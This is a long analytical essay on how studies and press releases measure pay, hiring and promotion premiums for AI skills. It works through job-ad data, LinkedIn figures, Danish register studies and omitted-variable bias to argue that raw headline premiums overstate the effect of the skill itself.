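LinkedIn has published the widest gap, at 121 percent. Its 2026 figures put advertised pay at about $177,000 for jobs that ask for AI skills and about $80,000 for jobs that don't. This is a raw gap, so it compares machine-learning engineers in San Francisco with shop assistants in Ohio.

PwC controlled only for sector when it calculated the 62 percent pay premium in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). It classed advertisements as AI jobs if they required at least one skill on Lightcast's AI list, then compared their average advertised pay in 2025 with that of all other jobs in the same sector. The 62 percent is the average gap across 16 sectors. Among the eight sectors that PwC shows separately, the gap ranges from 16 percent in government to 118 percent in consumer markets.

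This method does not match advertisements by occupation, so it compares a law firm's advertisement for a lawyer who can use AI with the same firm's advertisement for a receptionist. PwC nevertheless describes it as comparing "similar workers who differ only in whether they possess AI skills", and gives the example of two lawyers. In the same paragraph, PwC adds that its estimates do not control for education, experience or location. Its press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), omits that caveat and presents the 62 percent as the premium for workers with AI skills.

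The 118 percent gap is the clearest example of the problem. Most vacancies at a retail chain are in shops and warehouses, while those that mention AI are probably at head office. PwC attributes the 150 percent gap in US consumer markets to specialised, high-value roles. Differences between countries probably matter less, because the gap across the same eight sectors averages 69 percent in the United States alone and 65 percent worldwide.

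PwC's US analysis suggests that the 62 percent is not a premium for specialist skill, although PwC calls these vacancies "AI specialist jobs". It divides AI jobs into developer roles, which need advanced AI skills, and user roles, which need only AI literacy or applied AI skills. Manufacturing has the highest share of developer roles of any sector shown, at only 14.3 percent. The large majority of AI jobs are therefore user roles, and their high average pay probably depends more on which jobs mention AI than on what the skill is worth.

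### How the UK premium tripled in a year

PwC's UK figures show how much the measured premium can change from year to year. PwC put it at 14 percent in 2024, according to The Star's *UK firms offer wage premium for AI workers in bid for growth* (2024), at 11 percent in the next edition, and at 34.2 percent in *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). Employers are unlikely to have tripled the premium they pay for the same skill in twelve months, and the method allows several other explanations.

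The premium can change when the mix of jobs that ask for AI skills changes. Suppose advertisements without AI skills in the legal sector offer £40,000 on average. In the first year, 80 percent of the AI advertisements are for administrators at £38,000 and 20 percent are for solicitors at £70,000. They average £44,400, a premium of 11 percent. In the second year, firms ask for AI skills in more of their solicitor advertisements, and the split becomes half and half. The average rises to £54,000 and the premium to 35 percent, although no job pays more than before.

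The group of UK advertisements asking for AI skills changed a great deal. PwC counted 182,000 in 2022, 119,000 in 2023, 112,000 in 2024 and 180,000 in 2025. According to CXM's *PwC Report Suggests Users With AI Skills Are at a Premium* (2026), demand for model builders and machine-learning engineers did not drive the latest growth. This fits the solicitor example better than it fits a shortage of specialists.

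The change in mix would have to be large, though. If the country is treated as one sector and 112,000 of the 2025 advertisements still offered 11 percent more pay than non-AI jobs, the other 68,000 would have to offer 72 percent more to bring the average up to 34 percent. So other causes may well have contributed. If PwC averages the UK sectors as it does the global ones, a small sector can change the UK average a lot. If the premium in one of 16 sectors rises from 20 to 200 percent, a simple average rises by 11 points. A longer skill list can also bring in better-paid jobs, and PwC had already lengthened its list for the 2025 edition.

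### Premiums with more held constant

Lightcast's headline premium is 28 percent, less than half of PwC's, although PwC gets its advertisements from Lightcast. The same source can produce very different estimates, depending on which countries and years an analyst includes and how the analyst averages them.

*Skills or Degree?* (Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany, 2025), a University of Oxford study of about eleven million UK vacancies from 2018 to mid-2024, estimates a pay premium of 23 percent for AI skills. Its regression estimates the value of degrees alongside that of AI skills, so the 23 percent doesn't include the extra pay that employers offer to graduates in general. The premium for AI skills was higher than for any degree below a PhD, which had a premium of 33 percent. These figures describe requirements in advertisements, so they are a limited guide for anyone choosing between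 a short course and a master's programme. An employer that asks for AI skills may well take a degree for granted and leave it out. Mentions of university requirements in AI vacancies fell by 15 percent between 2018 and 2023, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards hiring for skills.

Castaneda and colleagues' estimate of a US premium of nearly 30 percent controls only partly for education and experience. In their sample, 46 percent of advertisements list no education requirement and 55 percent list no experience requirement, and the regression treats "none listed" as a separate category. Advertisements for a senior data scientist and a cleaner can therefore fall into the same category on both measures if neither employer states the requirements.

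The wage regression by Castaneda and colleagues leaves out occupation, but their results hint at how much of the premium comes from it. AI jobs advertise about 34 percent more pay than other jobs among advertisements that don't offer remote work, and about 16 percent more among those that do. They interpret the smaller difference as employers offering remote work in place of some of the extra pay. But remote jobs are nearly all desk jobs, so restricting the comparison to them also removes nurses, drivers and shop staff from the non-AI group. If that is the main reason for the drop, about half of the 34 percent reflects the kind of work rather than AI.

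The premium has also risen. It was 24 to 26 percent through 2022, depending on which benefit the equation included, and 30 to 35 percent after that. It rose most at small and medium-sized firms. Castaneda and colleagues acknowledge that an AI job may differ more from a small firm's typical vacancy than from a large firm's. The measured premium could therefore have risen as small firms began to advertise AI jobs, even if no employer raised its offer.

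Rony did hold occupation constant, along with region, and found a premium of about 9 percent for AI skills. The comparison group is also narrower, consisting only of advertisements that mention information and communication technology (ICT) skills, so the 9 percent is the premium for AI skills in jobs that already involve computing. ICT skills themselves carried a premium of about 7 percent. Interpersonal skills carried none, probably because about 90 percent of advertisements ask for them. User-level AI skill may also lose its premium if it becomes that common. Rony's data end in the year ChatGPT came out, so we can learn very little about chatbots from the 9 percent.

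### The same firm and the same occupation

Adding controls one at a time to a single dataset is a much better test than comparing studies. Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues did this in *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (2021) and, as Castaneda and colleagues report, found significant premiums for AI skills both within the same firm and within the same job title. Comparing within a firm removes the effect of rich companies tending to ask for AI skills. Comparing within a title, such as "data analyst", is usually stricter than comparing within an occupation, but a title such as "AI engineer" almost never appears without an AI skill, so those vacancies hardly affect the estimate.

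Koll and colleagues offer the most detailed version. They used 53.4 million US advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that gave the pay, employer, industry, occupation and place. They mainly studied new skills of every kind, and counted a skill as new if less than 1 percent of the advertisements listing it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in 2010 or 2011. ChatGPT and TikTok qualify, but Microsoft Office does not. They found 2,046 skills that met this definition, and 9 percent of the advertisements list at least one.

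The regressions use fixed effects, which give each group its own baseline level of pay. With a fixed effect for each firm, for instance, an advertisement from Google counts as well paid only if it offers more than Google usually does. The regressions also hold constant the number of skills listed, so the coefficient measures the difference in pay between an advertisement that lists a new skill and one that lists an older skill instead.

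Advertisements listing a new skill offered 6.5 percent more pay, with separate baselines for occupation, industry and county in each year. Adding a baseline for each firm cut the premium to 4.3 percent, so about a third of it arose because better-paying firms ask for new skills more often. Letting each firm's baseline change from year to year made almost no difference (4.4 percent). In the tightest comparison, each combination of industry, occupation, county and year, such as hospital nurses in Cook County in 2023, also had its own baseline, and the premium fell to 2.4 percent. In that comparison, 7.5 million advertisements, or 14 percent of the sample, did not contribute to the estimate because they had no close match.

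The 2 to 4 percent in the paper's summary is therefore the premium for any newly emerging skill, not for AI skills in particular. Koll and colleagues estimated the AI premium separately. They started from Lightcast's and the Stanford AI Index's lists and had ChatGPT sort the new skills into those for building AI tools, those for using them, and the rest.

| New skill listed | With firm, occupation, industry and county baselines | In the tightest comparison |
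|---|---|---|
| Any AI skill | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| AI developer skill | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| AI user skill | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Any skill unrelated to AI | 2.8% | 1.6% |

The developer premium holds up fairly well, but the user premium falls by almost two-thirds, to about the same level as the premium for new skills unrelated to AI. On a full-time job at the sample's average of $30.68 an hour, a 1.4 percent premium is worth about $900 a year. This is consistent with Payscale's finding that most employers offered no premium for AI ability, and it makes the 62 percent figure a poor basis for selling prompting courses.

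The premium also rose with the number of new skills. In the strictest comparison, it was 1.6 percent for one new skill, 3.2 percent for two and 6.0 percent for four or more. Employers do not appear to pay extra for a newly coined job title alone. Pay was 0.3 percent lower in advertisements with a new title but no new skill, and about 3.6 percent higher in those with both.

A tight comparison can also leave out part of the pay gain a reader wants to know about. Suppose a bookkeeper learns machine learning and moves to a bank as a data analyst on much higher pay. Most of that gain comes from changing occupation and employer, and the tightest regression controls for both. The 4.0 percent is what employers add for an AI skill in an otherwise similar job, so it is the relevant figure for someone who plans to stay in the same kind of job. It probably understates the gain for someone hoping to change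 career, but the wider gaps overstate it because they include everything else that makes data analysts better paid than bookkeepers.

### Why the estimates are not one series

Arranged by how much each holds constant, the main estimates look like a single premium that shrinks as the comparison gets fairer.

| Source | Advertisements | Held constant | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 2026 figures | Nothing | 121% |
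| PwC | 27 countries and territories, 2025 | Sector | 62% |
| Castaneda and colleagues | US, 2018–2025 | Education, experience, industry, state, year | Nearly 30% by the end of 2025 |
| Bone and colleagues | UK, 2018 to mid-2024 | Education, among other factors | 23% |
| Rony | UK, 2016–2022, only those mentioning ICT | Occupation, region | About 9% |
| Koll and colleagues, new AI skills | US, 2020–2024 | Occupation, industry, county, firm, year, number of skills | 4.0% to 7.6% |
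| Koll and colleagues, all new skills | US, 2020–2024 | The same | 2.4% to 4.4% |

That impression comes partly from which studies happen to exist. The rows cover different countries and years, and they use different definitions of an AI skill. Koll and colleagues exclude any AI skill that employers already asked for fairly often in 2010, while PwC and Castaneda and colleagues include such skills. The UK figures even contradict the impression. PwC's gaps of 14 and 11 percent, which held only the sector constant, were smaller than the 23 percent that Bone and colleagues found when controlling for education.

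Only comparing estimates within the same study shows how much controls matter. For new skills in general, Koll and colleagues' further controls reduced the premium from 6.5 to 2.4 percent. Applying the same proportion to LinkedIn's 121 percent to estimate how much of that gap would remain would be guesswork, because occupation was already held constant in the 6.5 percent estimate.

### Missing pay and wide ranges

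Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023), in *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, found that only 14 percent of US job advertisements stated pay. Six percent gave a single figure and 8 percent gave a range. The gap between the top and bottom of the range averaged 28 percent of its midpoint, as in $32,000 to $42,000.

The advertisements that state pay are also unusual. Batra and colleagues found that advertised pay was 40 percent higher than pay in official statistics in low-wage occupations and 20 percent lower in high-wage ones. An occupation that pays $100,000 would appear in the data at $80,000, and one that pays $30,000 at $42,000. This narrows the gap between occupations. Since AI skills are concentrated in well-paid occupations, raw gaps such as LinkedIn's should, if anything, be too small. High-wage firms also disclosed the least about pay, with more and wider ranges. In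 the working paper's abstract, Batra and colleagues warn that bias in regressions can get worse as pay information becomes scarcer.

Pay disclosure has improved much since then. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that the share of US advertisements with salary information had more than tripled since 2018. Ten states and the District of Columbia had passed laws requiring employers to publish a "good faith" pay range. In Canada, 57 percent of advertisements on Indeed gave pay in June 2026, up from about 20 percent six years earlier. Koll and colleagues started their wage analysis in 2020 for this reason.

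Castaneda and colleagues also found that employers state pay about equally often for AI jobs (35.2 percent) and other jobs (35.6 percent), which rules out the objection that employers state pay mainly when advertising AI jobs. But the jobs without stated pay could still differ between the two groups, for example if the firms that pay AI engineers most are also the ones that leave pay out of their advertisements.

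The new laws also make trends harder to study, because they came into force state by state and so kept changing which advertisements include pay. Castaneda and colleagues had 1.7 million such advertisements for the five years to 2022 and 1.8 million for the three years after. Some of the apparent rise in the AI premium may come from employers who had always paid those salaries and only recently had to publish them. Holding the state and year constant helps only if the employers in each state that recently began publishing pay offer the same AI premium as the rest.

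Wide pay ranges make the premium harder to measure even when every advertisement gives a range. A person hired at the top of a $32,000 to $42,000 range earns 31 percent more than one hired at the bottom, a bigger gap than most of the adjusted premiums in the table. Over millions of advertisements these differences average out, unless ranges for AI jobs are systematically wider or new hires tend to start below the middle. Koll and colleagues checked this by keeping only advertisements with a single figure, and the premium for any new skill in the tightest comparison fell from 2.4 to 1.4 percent. They suggest that firms which publish exact pay may have more standardised pay scales, which would narrow the differences. That is plausible, but part of the original premium could equally come from using midpoints.

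### An offer for a job

Hazell and Taska (2025), whom Koll and colleagues cite, found that pay in Lightcast's advertisements closely tracks what newly hired workers report in the US government's household survey, when compared by state, industry and occupation. This is the main reply to the objection that an advertised salary is only an opening offer. Hazell and Taska argue that vacancies fill too quickly for the figures to become outdated and that many workers accept the posted wage without bargaining.

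This is good evidence that advertised pay is realistic on average, but weaker evidence about AI premiums. The survey does not record AI skills, so it cannot show whether advertised pay matches actual wages for AI jobs within an occupation. Applicants with scarce specialist skills can presumably bargain the most, so their advertised premium could be lower than the one they actually receive.

Advertisements also describe jobs, while public claims about the premium are usually about people. In the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026), a member of the Oxford team describes the 23 percent as the higher advertised salary that "candidates with AI-related skills" command. The study covered only vacancies, and some employers may have listed the skill as preferred rather than required. Koll and colleagues more carefully describe their estimates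 as what firms are willing to offer to fill a post that requires new skills, and advertisements are the right data for measuring that.

Job advertisements do not capture two kinds of career reward. The first is the difference in pay between people hired for the same post. If an employer offers $60,000 to $80,000 and pays $78,000 to an applicant who handles AI tools well, the data still show the $70,000 midpoint, whether or not the advertisement mentioned AI. The second is any raise within a worker's current job. People are more likely to learn user-level skills than specialist skills in the job they already have, so advertisements probably miss more of the value of user-level skills.

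## Measuring hiring, pay and promotion for individual workers

Researchers have to follow individual workers to see what they earn after a vacancy has closed, or whether they move up into a job that was never advertised. A new job usually appears on a worker's online profile, pay appears in payroll and tax records, and some promotions appear only in an employer's personnel files. The evidence can therefore be strong for one outcome and weak for another, even when a single claim covers all three.

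### Hiring

LinkedIn published its 78 percent figure in a press release on 27 October 2026, when it relaunched its research site on jobs and skills as LinkedIn Pulse. *LinkedIn launches data insights hub* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's marketing chief, who presented the site as a help with career decisions. According to Rijo, the figure compares members who list AI literacy skills with members who do not. As with its 1.2 percent figure, LinkedIn did not explain its method, so readers can't tell over what period it counted hires, or whether it held age, occupation or anything else constant. Until LinkedIn explains, it is safest to treat the 78 percent as an unadjusted gap between the two groups.

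Within two weeks, the claim had changed. *AI Literacy as a Hiring and Promotion Multiplier* (2026), from the résumé-checking service Past the Bots, credited the figure to the 2024 Work Trend Index, a report by Microsoft and LinkedIn, and promised that AI skills "lift your hire odds by 78%". The 78 percent in that index is the share of people using generative AI at work who bring their own tools, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI skills are becoming more important than job experience* (2024). "Lift" is also wrong, because LinkedIn compared two groups of people and did not test the effect of adding a skill to anyone's profile.

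Inactive profiles in the comparison group can make AI skills look more rewarding than they are. LinkedIn counts hires from profile updates, so someone who has abandoned their profile can never count as hired, and Rijo points out that LinkedIn did not say how many of its members are active. Suppose everyone who keeps a profile up to date has a 10 percent chance of starting a new job in a given year, with or without AI skills. Suppose also that everyone who lists AI skills keeps their profile up to date, while 44 percent of other members have abandoned theirs. The recorded hiring rate would be 10 percent for members who list AI skills and 5.6 percent for the others. The first group would seem nearly 80 percent more likely to be hired, even though the skills made no difference.

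LinkedIn may well have excluded inactive members, and the same release suggests that they are not the main cause of the hiring gap. It reports that members who list AI literacy skills are 11 percent more likely to get a promotion. An abandoned profile shows neither new jobs nor promotions, so if abandoned profiles alone had produced the hiring gap, the promotion gap should be about as wide.

Job hunting would explain the two figures better. People tend to polish their profiles when they want to leave, and they are then much more likely to have a new employer six months later than a promotion from the old one. But a real effect of the skill could produce the same pattern. A recruiter who has never met the applicant has to rely on the profile, while a boss has already seen the person's work, so listing a skill should help more with hiring than with promotion. LinkedIn's figures can't distinguish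 between these explanations. They also can't show whether the skill came before the job, since many people update their skills just after starting a new one.

The two groups probably differ in other ways too. According to LinkedIn figures reported by Rijo, women make up about a quarter of new AI hires, and more than 90 percent of AI roles in 2025 went to people with at least a bachelor's degree. Those figures describe people in AI jobs, but if the members who list AI literacy skills are also mostly men with degrees, the raw gap includes any difference in how often men with degrees and other members change jobs.

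A hire doesn't always improve a worker's position, either. Founder was among the ten fastest-growing roles on LinkedIn in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and India between July and September 2026. A programmer who loses her job and starts a one-person AI consultancy adds a new employer to her profile. Unless LinkedIn excludes such cases, she counts as a successful hire in the AI group even if she has no clients.

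### Time between jobs

A better way to study hiring is to start with people who are out of work and measure how long they take to find a job. Researchers did this with US LinkedIn profiles from 2015 to 2021, for skills of every kind. They estimated the hazard, the chance that someone still between jobs starts a new one in the next short period. Their model let skill lists change over time, so a skill added in the fourth month did not count in the first three. They also weighted people so that those with long and short lists were similar on the other recorded characteristics.

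The median gap between jobs was around six months. It was about 0.7 months shorter among people with ten more self-added skills, and about 0.4 months shorter among people with ten more skills endorsed by other members. This is a little surprising, because endorsed skills would presumably count for more if employers valued the list as evidence of ability. Perhaps self-added skills help recruiters find a profile in a search, or perhaps people who add skills are trying harder to find work.

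These results help in judging LinkedIn's figure. If the chance of finding a job is the same every month, a higher chance shortens the median gap in proportion. Ten extra skills go with a median gap of 5.3 months instead of 6, which implies a chance about 13 percent higher. A chance 78 percent higher would shorten the gap to 3.4 months. On the same scale, that corresponds to about 46 extra skills, more than twice the length of the average list in Dorn and colleagues' sample. The comparison is rough, because LinkedIn's figure includes people who already have jobs and the profiles in the sample date from before ChatGPT. Still, one or two AI skills are unlikely to make as much difference as 46 extra skills, so much of the 78 percent probably reflects differences between people who list AI skills and people who don't.

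Gaps between jobs on profiles are an imperfect measure of hiring. Someone who left a job in March and started another in September can extend the dates to hide the gap, and people who edit their profiles this carefully may also list more skills. A gap also ends when someone takes a worse job, so a short one can mean that the person could not afford to wait.

### Pay that researchers can observe

Online freelance platforms show workers' skills alongside the price of their work. Fabian Stephany and Ole Teutloff used such data to estimate the value of 962 skills and found that AI skills raised freelancers' pay by 21 percent on average. They attribute much of a skill's value to complementarity, meaning how many other skills it combines with and how well paid those skills are. On this view, the gain from AI skills varies widely between workers. Machine learning may be worth a lot to someone who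 already knows statistics and finance, but little to someone who can't yet combine it with other skills.

Freelance rates are much closer to real earnings than pay imputed from a job title, but they don't show how many hours a person works. A freelancer who raises her hourly rate from $50 to $60 and loses a quarter of her hours earns 10 percent less. People who list a skill but win no work may also be missing from the pay data, which would make the skill look more rewarding than it is. Freelancers also have to keep selling to strangers, so a visible skill list probably matters more to them than to employees whose managers already know their work.

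Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used official pay records to study employees in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, to invite 115,000 workers to a survey about their use of AI chatbots. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark had drawn the sample from its own registers, so the researchers could link each response to monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation.

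They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups' pay changed over the same period. Suppose chatbot users earned 50,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT came out and 53,000 two years later, while the pay of similar workers who don't use chatbots went from 45,000 to 47,700. The users earned 11 percent more at both times, and both groups' pay rose by 6 percent, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Researchers can check whether pay grew at the same rate in earlier years, but not whether it would have kept doing so.

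Humlum and Vestergaard found that the average effects of chatbots on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 percent. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day, reported large productivity gains or worked for firms that encouraged and invested in chatbots. Slow pay-setting probably doesn't fully explain this, since most of these workers negotiate with their employers every year.

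The paper's first version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), suggests why the effect is so small. Chatbots saved users an average of 3 percent of their time, and employers passed on little of that gain as higher wages. Even if employers had passed on half of it, pay would have risen by only 1.5 percent, an increase that the 2026 version does not rule out. The 2026 version also finds that 85 percent of users spent the saved time on other job tasks.

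### Using AI and having an AI skill

Humlum and Vestergaard measured who uses chatbots, not who uses them well or lists them on a profile. A lawyer who pastes every email into ChatGPT and sends the output without checking it is a daily user, while a colleague who knows when a chatbot's legal citations need checking might use it twice a month, or not at all if the firm forbids it.

Chatbot use also depends heavily on the employer. In workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 percent of workers had used them at work and roughly 7 percent did so daily. In workplaces that did all three, the shares were 93 and 28 percent. Much of the difference between users and non-users therefore comes from their employers, and self-declared skill lists don't show how much support an employer provided.

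The Danish result therefore does not rule out a reward for skill at using chatbots. Suppose one chatbot user in ten is very good at it and earns 10 percent more as a result, while the others earn nothing extra. The average effect is 1 percent, too small for the study to detect. The results for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains make this less likely, because skilled users should be more common in those groups. But the study did not test how well people used chatbots, and self-reported productivity gains are a weak substitute for a test.

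The study also provides little evidence about specialist skill. Software developers are one of the 11 occupations, but using a chatbot to write code doesn't require knowing how to build a chatbot. The figure of 21 percent for freelancers and the Danish figure of zero could both be accurate, since they concern different skills, kinds of work and ways of setting pay.

Comparing users with non-users also leaves out any gain that both groups share. According to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. If AI increases demand for software developers, those who never open a chatbot may get the same raises as those who do. The occupation's average pay would rise, but a comparison of users and non-users within it would show no effect. The occupational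 result shows even less about individual skill, because an occupation's pay can rise without AI users gaining more than their colleagues.

### Gains from changing occupation

Humlum and Vestergaard did find that chatbot users have been significantly more likely to switch occupations since chatbots arrived, most often into IT support and clerical jobs, which don't require formal credentials. By December 2024, users worked more in their latest occupation than non-users did, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. Workers who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings.

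The 12 points do not establish a return to AI skill, because the comparison group is other employed workers. Most of them presumably stayed in their occupations, while people who switch often do so for better pay. Comparing chatbot users who switched with non-users who switched would be more informative. The 12 points also add very little to average earnings. If four extra people in every 100 users switched and each gained 12 percent, the average would rise by about half a percent.

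Even so, moves between occupations could matter for a worker such as a bookkeeper who learns machine learning and becomes a data analyst. An average over all users hides that worker's pay gain if most people with the same skill stay in their occupations. An individual's pay record over several years can show the gain if it includes their occupation and the date they acquired the skill.

### Reading promotions from profiles

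LinkedIn did not explain how it counted the promotions behind its 11 percent figure. Researchers who use profiles usually look for a second job entry with the same employer. They give each title a seniority level, such as 2 for "analyst" and 3 for "senior analyst", and count a promotion when the later title has the higher level. This invented example shows how the method can miscount promotions for four colleagues who joined a firm as analysts in 2021.

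| Colleague | What happened in 2024 | What the profile shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | She became a senior analyst | Both titles, with dates | Promotion |
| Ben | He became a senior analyst | "Senior analyst" since 2021, because he overwrote the old title | No promotion |
| Carla | Her department renamed its analysts "senior analysts" | Both titles, with dates | Promotion |
| Dev | He moved up a pay grade and kept his title | "Analyst" since 2021 | No promotion |

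Three of the four moved up, but the method counts only two promotions, and one of them, Carla's, isn't real. Ben's profile also wrongly makes it look as if the firm hired him at a senior level.

Missing entries distort the comparison less if they are equally common in both groups. If everyone records 80 percent of their promotions, the ratio between the groups' promotion rates stays the same. But people who list AI skills may also keep more complete profiles. If they record 80 percent of their promotions and everyone else records 72 percent, they will seem 11 percent more likely to be promoted even if both groups are promoted equally often. That is the same figure LinkedIn reports.

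New titles could add to the error. When a marketing manager becomes "head of AI marketing" with the same duties and pay, software that ranks "head" above "manager" will record a promotion. The new title also gives the person a reason to add AI skills to their profile at the same time.

The rule also requires the employer to stay the same. An analyst who leaves one bank to become a senior analyst at another counts as a hire, not a promotion, although many people move up this way. If AI skills help people get better offers elsewhere, they could lower the number of recorded promotions while speeding up careers.

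### A model that predicts promotions almost perfectly

Eneye, Malla and Paudel (2025), in *LinkedIn Profile Characteristics and Professional Success Indicators*, used machine learning on 62,706 profiles to predict how many promotions each person had received. They present the study as a source of practical advice for LinkedIn users. Their best model explained 99.7 percent of the variation, which is far too high for something as hard to predict as promotion. The result is this high because of one of the variables they used as a predictor.

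They call this variable the career progression rate and define it as

promotions / (average length of previous jobs × number of previous jobs + length of current job)

The denominator of the promotion rate is roughly the length of the person's career. For example, someone with four previous jobs averaging three years each and three years in the current job has a career length of 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 years. With three promotions, the rate is 3/15, or 0.2 a year. The model receives this rate along with total experience and the length of the current job, so it can predict the number of promotions just by multiplying the rate by the career length, which gives 0.2 × 15 = 3.

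The importance scores, which measure how much a model relies on each predictor, fit this explanation. The career progression rate accounts for 47 to 48 percent, the length of the current job for 30 to 31 percent, and total experience for about 21 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the other predictors. However, the scores may contain an error. The four models form two pairs, and within each pair the scores match to four decimal places, though different methods would hardly ever agree that closely.

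Leaving out the career progression rate would fix the circularity but not the problem with career length. Someone who has worked for 20 years has had more chances to move up than someone who has worked for three, so total experience predicts past promotions even among people who are equally good at their jobs. Dorn and colleagues found that skill lists also grow with experience, so any study that counts past promotions will tend to find that people who list more skills have had more promotions. None of the predictors Eneye and colleagues describe measures skill, so their study provides no evidence on AI skills.

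A sounder study would record each worker's skill list on one date and count only later promotions, per year of work. Someone promoted once in five years and someone promoted four times in 20 have the same rate, 0.2 a year. The study would also have to compare workers at the same level, because people early in their careers often move up faster than people near the top. These steps would still leave the errors listed in the table above.

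### Employers' policies on AI and promotion

Surveys of employers give the largest figures on promotion. The HR-software company HiBob (2026) surveyed 1,200 managers, 200 in each of six markets, in February and March 2026. *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67 percent of the managers said their organisation linked AI proficiency to promotions. Half said it affected performance ratings, and 28 percent said it explicitly affected pay.

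These managers were not typical, because they all worked at organisations with 50 to 5,000 employees and had taken part in decisions about AI in the previous year. The survey therefore missed firms that had made no such decisions. HiBob also used the results to develop an AI skills framework and assessment tool, so it has some interest in showing that employers need them.

A survey of stated policies also doesn't measure promotions. TechRadar's *Want to get promoted at work?* reported that the survey showed workers with the right AI skills are the most likely to be promoted, with a UK figure of 63 percent. With 200 UK respondents, that is about 126 managers describing what their organisations do. The figure doesn't show how many people were promoted, or whether they were better with AI than those who weren't.

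Managers may also find such a policy hard to apply. In its report, HiBob calls for a shared framework of AI skills so that managers can judge performance fairly, which implies that many firms lack one. Only 36 percent of respondents considered their firm's direct managers highly prepared to build AI skills in their teams. Without an agreed standard, managers could easily judge "AI proficiency" by how often employees talk about tools such as ChatGPT.

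Even when managers apply an AI criterion for promotion well, it may change who moves up without changing how many people do. A department with three senior posts to fill each year will make three promotions with or without the criterion. The criterion may also not matter for long, since 75 percent of the managers HiBob surveyed expected moderate AI proficiency to be standard in most non-technical roles by 2028.

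Pay could lag behind promotion for the same reason. If an employer rewards AI skill with promotion but not directly with higher pay, a skilled user may earn nothing extra until a higher post opens. A study of pay within the same job would then find no premium, even though the skill could raise earnings a few years later.

Surveys of workers come closer because they cover promotions that have happened. In Google's survey with Ipsos, for example, "AI fluent" workers were about four times as likely to report a promotion. But these workers were only 5 percent of the 4,464 respondents, or about 223 people. Respondents also reported both their own AI use and their own promotions, and a confident worker may overstate both. Workers also differ in what they count as a promotion, so one might report a new title while another might not mention a new pay grade.

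Personnel records would settle most of these questions. They normally show the date of a promotion, the grade before and after, and the change in pay, and they would record Ben and Dev correctly. None of the promotion figures here comes from such records. HiBob's 67 percent describes policies, Google's result depends on workers' memories, and LinkedIn's 11 percent depends on what members put on their profiles. Together they are weak evidence that AI skills speed up promotion. Personnel records, however, stop when someone leaves. If the people with the best AI skills are also the most likely to take a better job elsewhere, their old firm's records won't show that they advanced.

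## Separating AI skill from tenure, education and occupation

Even in perfect personnel records, a useless skill can look valuable. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and half of them list AI skills. Each year the company promotes 20 percent of employees with long tenure (many years at the company) and 8 percent of those with short tenure. AI skills make no difference to either rate. But 70 percent of the people who list AI skills have long tenure, compared with 30 percent of those who don't.

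| Employees | Long tenure | Promotions | Short tenure | Promotions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List AI skills | 700 | 140 | 300 | 24 | 16.4% |
| Don't list them | 300 | 60 | 700 | 56 | 11.6% |

People who list AI skills appear 41 percent more likely to be promoted, but only because a larger share of them have long tenure. The promotion rate is 20 percent for people with long tenure and 8 percent for people with short tenure, whether or not they list AI skills.

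A much smaller difference in tenure could produce the 11 percent promotion gap that LinkedIn reports. At these promotion rates, the gap would appear if 41 percent of the people who list AI skills had long tenure, compared with 30 percent of the others. Ignoring tenure can also make AI skills look harmful. If the company promoted 20 percent of newcomers and 8 percent of long-serving staff, the same 2,000 people would have overall promotion rates of 11.6 percent for those who list AI skills and 16.4 percent for the others.

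### The omitted-variable formula

For pay, a short formula gives the size of the error. Suppose pay depends on an AI skill and on experience:

ln(pay) = a + b × AI + g × experience + e

People with the skill have average log pay of a + b + g × (their average experience). People without it have a + g × (their average experience). A researcher who leaves experience out of the regression simply compares these two averages, and so finds

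estimated premium = b + g × d

where d is the difference in average experience between the two groups. Economists call g × d the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if experience doesn't affect pay, or if both groups have the same amount of it. When the regression includes other factors, d is the difference in experience that remains after holding those factors constant.

If people who list AI skills have four more years of experience than people who don't, and each year adds 3 log points to pay, they will earn 12 log points more, or about 13 percent, even if the skill itself adds nothing. A comparison that ignores experience would attribute that gap to the skill. The gap is several times the 2 to 4 percent premium that Koll and colleagues found for new skills in closely matched advertisements.

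A pay gain of three log points per year of experience is realistic only early in a career. Krueger (1991, *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*) estimated that the first year of experience added about 2.7 log points to US pay in the 1980s and that each later year added less. By his estimates, four extra years raised pay by about 10 log points for someone starting work, but by less than 4 for someone who had already worked for 20 years.

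When a regression leaves out several factors, the resulting biases add up and can cancel. Krueger put the value of a year of education at 7.5 log points in 1989. If people who list AI skills have four fewer years of experience than others but one more year of education, the bias is −12 log points from experience plus 7.5 from education, or −4.5 in total. The regression would then estimate a true premium of 4.5 log points as zero.

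### Who gets AI jobs and who uses AI

The direction of the bias therefore depends on who has the skills. LinkedIn's 2026 research covers new hires in AI jobs, a narrower group than people who list an AI skill. *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars* (Royle, 2026) reports that people aged 30 to 45 make up 60 percent of new heads of AI, whose median salary is $236,000. The younger Generation Z makes up more than two-thirds of new AI engineers, whose median salary is $166,000. Many AI engineers earn a lot with little experience, so a comparison that ignores experience probably understates their premium.

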